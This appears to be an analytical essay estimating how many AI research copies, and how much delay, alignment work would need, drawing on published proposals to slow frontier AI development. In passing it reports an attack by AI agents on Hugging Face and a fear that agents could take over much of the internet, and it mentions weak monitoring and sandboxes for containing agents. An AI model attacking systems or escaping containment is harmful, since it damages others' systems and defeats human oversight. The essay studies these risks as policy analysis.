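One copy working day and night at human speed does about 4.4 researcher-years of work a year. Before any losses, the workforce needed to meet a deadline is:

copies × speed = researcher-years needed ÷ (4.38 × years available)

This example uses a task of 1,000 researcher-years, a number chosen for easy arithmetic and not as an estimate of how hard alignment is. Finishing it in six months requires the number of copies times their speed to equal about 457, which could mean 457 copies at human speed or 46 at 10x. With two and a half years, the figure falls to about 91, or nine copies at 10x.

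Parallel loss raises these numbers. In the table, effective labour is copies^λ × speed, with two of the values that forecasters have chosen for λ.

| Time available | Speed | Copies with no loss | Copies if λ = 0.7 | Copies if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1x | 457 | 6,300 | 209,000 |
| 6 months | 10x | 46 | 235 | 2,100 |
| 2.5 years | 1x | 91 | 630 | 8,300 |
| 2.5 years | 10x | 9 | 24 | 83 |

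The table probably overstates the losses, because it compares the copies with a single researcher who never duplicates anyone's work. If a team of people would need 1,000 researcher-years, that figure already includes some duplication. Even so, only one entry is in the hundreds of thousands, and it combines a short deadline, severe losses and copies that are no faster than people. Most plans for large workforces assume copies at least 10 times as fast as people.

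A much larger task could also require that many copies. Two hundred thousand copies at 10x would do 4.4 million researcher-years of work in six months, which would take 1,000 people more than 4,000 years. With λ = 0.7, a task of 100,000 researcher-years would need about 170,000 copies at 10x to finish in six months. Either case could prove realistic, but a plan that relies on such numbers should give some reason to think the task is that large.

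Extra time is most valuable when parallel losses are severe. With five times as long, a company needs a fifth as many copies if there are no losses, a tenth as many if λ is 0.7, and a twenty-fifth as many if λ is 0.5. If copies duplicate a lot of work, the company would do better to run a few of them for longer.

More time also allows more work that has to happen in sequence. If each training run takes three months, researchers can do two consecutive runs in six months and ten in two and a half years. If they need to learn from each run before planning the next, more copies can't make up the difference. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for the same reason that the available time would matter even if AI systems did all the alignment work.

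### How much time have companies offered?

In his September essay, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time to advance alignment. He called the goal "pacing the frontier", also the name of a July 2026 open letter. He wanted companies to keep training models, but to take enough time to make them safe and let outside evaluators confirm it.

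The July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face also worried him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

Amodei did not connect the extra time to a number of AI researchers. In the example above, adding one or two years to a six-month deadline would reduce the required number of copies times their speed from 457 to 152 or 91, respectively. But much of what he wants to do with the time depends on more than labour. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four priorities as better operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. The operational work includes fixing weaknesses in monitoring and in the sandboxes meant to contain AI agents, which a company would want to do before it ran more of them.

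On 30 November, Amodei followed up with specific measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but argued that the industry should "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He proposed a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait voluntarily. It had also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

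*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published the next day, estimates how much these measures would delay AI progress. The estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model and are medians of very wide ranges. The table adds each delay to a six-month deadline for the same illustrative task, before losses.

| Measure | Delay | Copies × speed needed |
|---|---|---|
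| None | – | 457 |
| Starting one model's training six weeks late | 2–3 days | about 450 |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 2 weeks | 424 |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | 2 months | 342 |
| Amodei's extra year or two | 1–2 years | 152 to 91 |

For the waiting periods, the delay is measured to when AI can fully automate AI research. Lifland expects the waits to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by longer, about four weeks for the 14-day wait and 3.5 to 5 months for the longer one. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week postponement, but his estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

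By these estimates, Anthropic's voluntary measures would reduce the workforce needed for the task by less than a tenth. The mathematician Olle Häggström was blunter in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), where he compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and wanted to stop the car. He supposed that AI might need six more generations to reach dangerous capability once self-improvement takes off, and a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days.

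Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even counting the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI. If he is right, either the task is enormous or adding labour can't speed up a large part of it. He doesn't say which, but a bigger workforce would help much more in the first case.

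### What would a long delay cost?

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, tries to work out how much delay would be worthwhile. He starts with an idealized world in which everyone can slow down together and resume when it makes sense. Even in that world, about 0.75% of people would die during each year of delay, and some of them might have lived much longer with the help of safe superintelligence. Civilization would also still face other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, a risk he puts at about 0.1% a year.

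On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whether the main concern is people alive today or humanity's future. Carlsmith thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. He contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people alive now and concludes that a delay should last a few years at most.

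In both analyses, what matters most is how quickly the risk falls. A larger automated workforce could therefore make a delay more worthwhile, because more safety research would get done each year. It could also shorten the delay, since the easiest safety improvements would come sooner, leaving less to gain from waiting longer.

The harm from each year of delay may not stay constant, though. If AI makes it easier to build biological weapons, for example, each year of waiting could be more dangerous than the last. Carlsmith notes that AI tools might instead reduce such risks during the delay.

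### Moving AI labour to safety

A company can also assign more of its existing copies to safety research. The invented company described earlier runs 1,000 copies at 10x, with 5% of them on safety. In six months, those 50 copies would do about 1,100 researcher-years of work, enough for the illustrative task if there were no losses. If half of the company's copies worked on safety, they could do the same work in about 18 days.

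Moving copies to safety research would also take labour away from capabilities research. Raising safety's share from 5% to 50% would give it ten times as many copies and leave capabilities research with slightly more than half of its own. If λ were 0.5, safety's effective labour would grow 3.2 times, while capabilities research would lose only 27% of its effective labour. Safety would gain a lot because it started with so few copies, but the company's models would continue to improve fairly quickly. Slowing that improvement much more would require other limits, such as on experiment compute.

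Anthropic's waiting period redirects AI labour in this way for two weeks at a time. According to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, the rule applies only to research on making future models more capable, so the newest model can work on alignment and security from the start. If 1,000 copies at 10x spent all 14 days on safety, they would do almost 1,700 researcher-years of work. But Anthropic hasn't promised to use its new models on anything like this scale, and the rule still lets older models continue capabilities research.

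Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from its core capabilities teams to alignment and security, La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported. This could matter more than one would expect from the number of people moved, because people still have to decide which results to believe. During the delay, the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Such issues are easier to recognize once found than most problems in alignment research.

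It may be hard to tell whether a company has redirected its labour. For example, research that helps a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work, and that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule. The blog accepts that a delay probably happened, because Anthropic had also disclosed one to investors in October, and a false statement to them would have carried legal risk. METR had agreed that month to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, so outsiders may be able to check such claims in future.

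### Starting earlier, with weaker models

A company could instead start automated safety research sooner. Ten copies at 10x that started two and a half years before a deadline would do as much raw labour as 50 that started six months before. The earlier start would also give people more time to read the results.

But the early copies would be less capable, and so would the models they studied. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight.

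This supports using extra time now, but the same objection could apply again. Some problems of superintelligence may not appear in today's models, and a company that stopped improving its models for two years could not study those problems directly. Methods that work on today's models might then fail on the next ones, however much labour had gone into developing the methods.

Carlsmith would deal with this by applying restraint at every new level of capability. Companies would study the models they had, meet a safety standard, and only then build something more powerful. He doesn't assume that researchers will solve alignment once and for all during a single pause. He thinks the main purpose of slowing down is to allow alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI.

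Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still sees a case for building smarter models soon. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes him as writing that the strongest argument for doing so is "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki also wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer. His two statements are compatible if defence needs somewhat better models, but not the best a company could build at full speed.

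### When rivals don't slow down

A company that slows down by itself can wait only as long as its lead lasts, unless it is willing to fall behind. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

Other companies have supported a coordinated slowdown, at least in principle. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But President Trump rejected it, and China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its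 allies. He wants to prevent this partly by restricting China's access to advanced chips.

Carlsmith argues that rivals might still have good reason to slow down together. In his example, which uses invented percentages, a country that races and wins faces a 50% chance of human extinction, compared with 60% if its less careful rival wins. It therefore has a reason to race if its rival is racing. But if both go slowly, the chance of extinction falls to 10%. A country that expects its rival to go slowly would add 40 percentage points of risk by racing, and could easily prefer to go slowly too. The argument fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger or thinks the other is cheating.

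Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race, while looking for ways to slow China down.

Safety researchers would then have only as much time as the American lead allowed, and the number of copies could matter much more. To do the illustrative 1,000 researcher-years of work in one month, a company would need 274 copies at 10x if there were no losses, or 75,000 if λ were 0.5. With two and a half years and λ still at 0.5, it would need 83.
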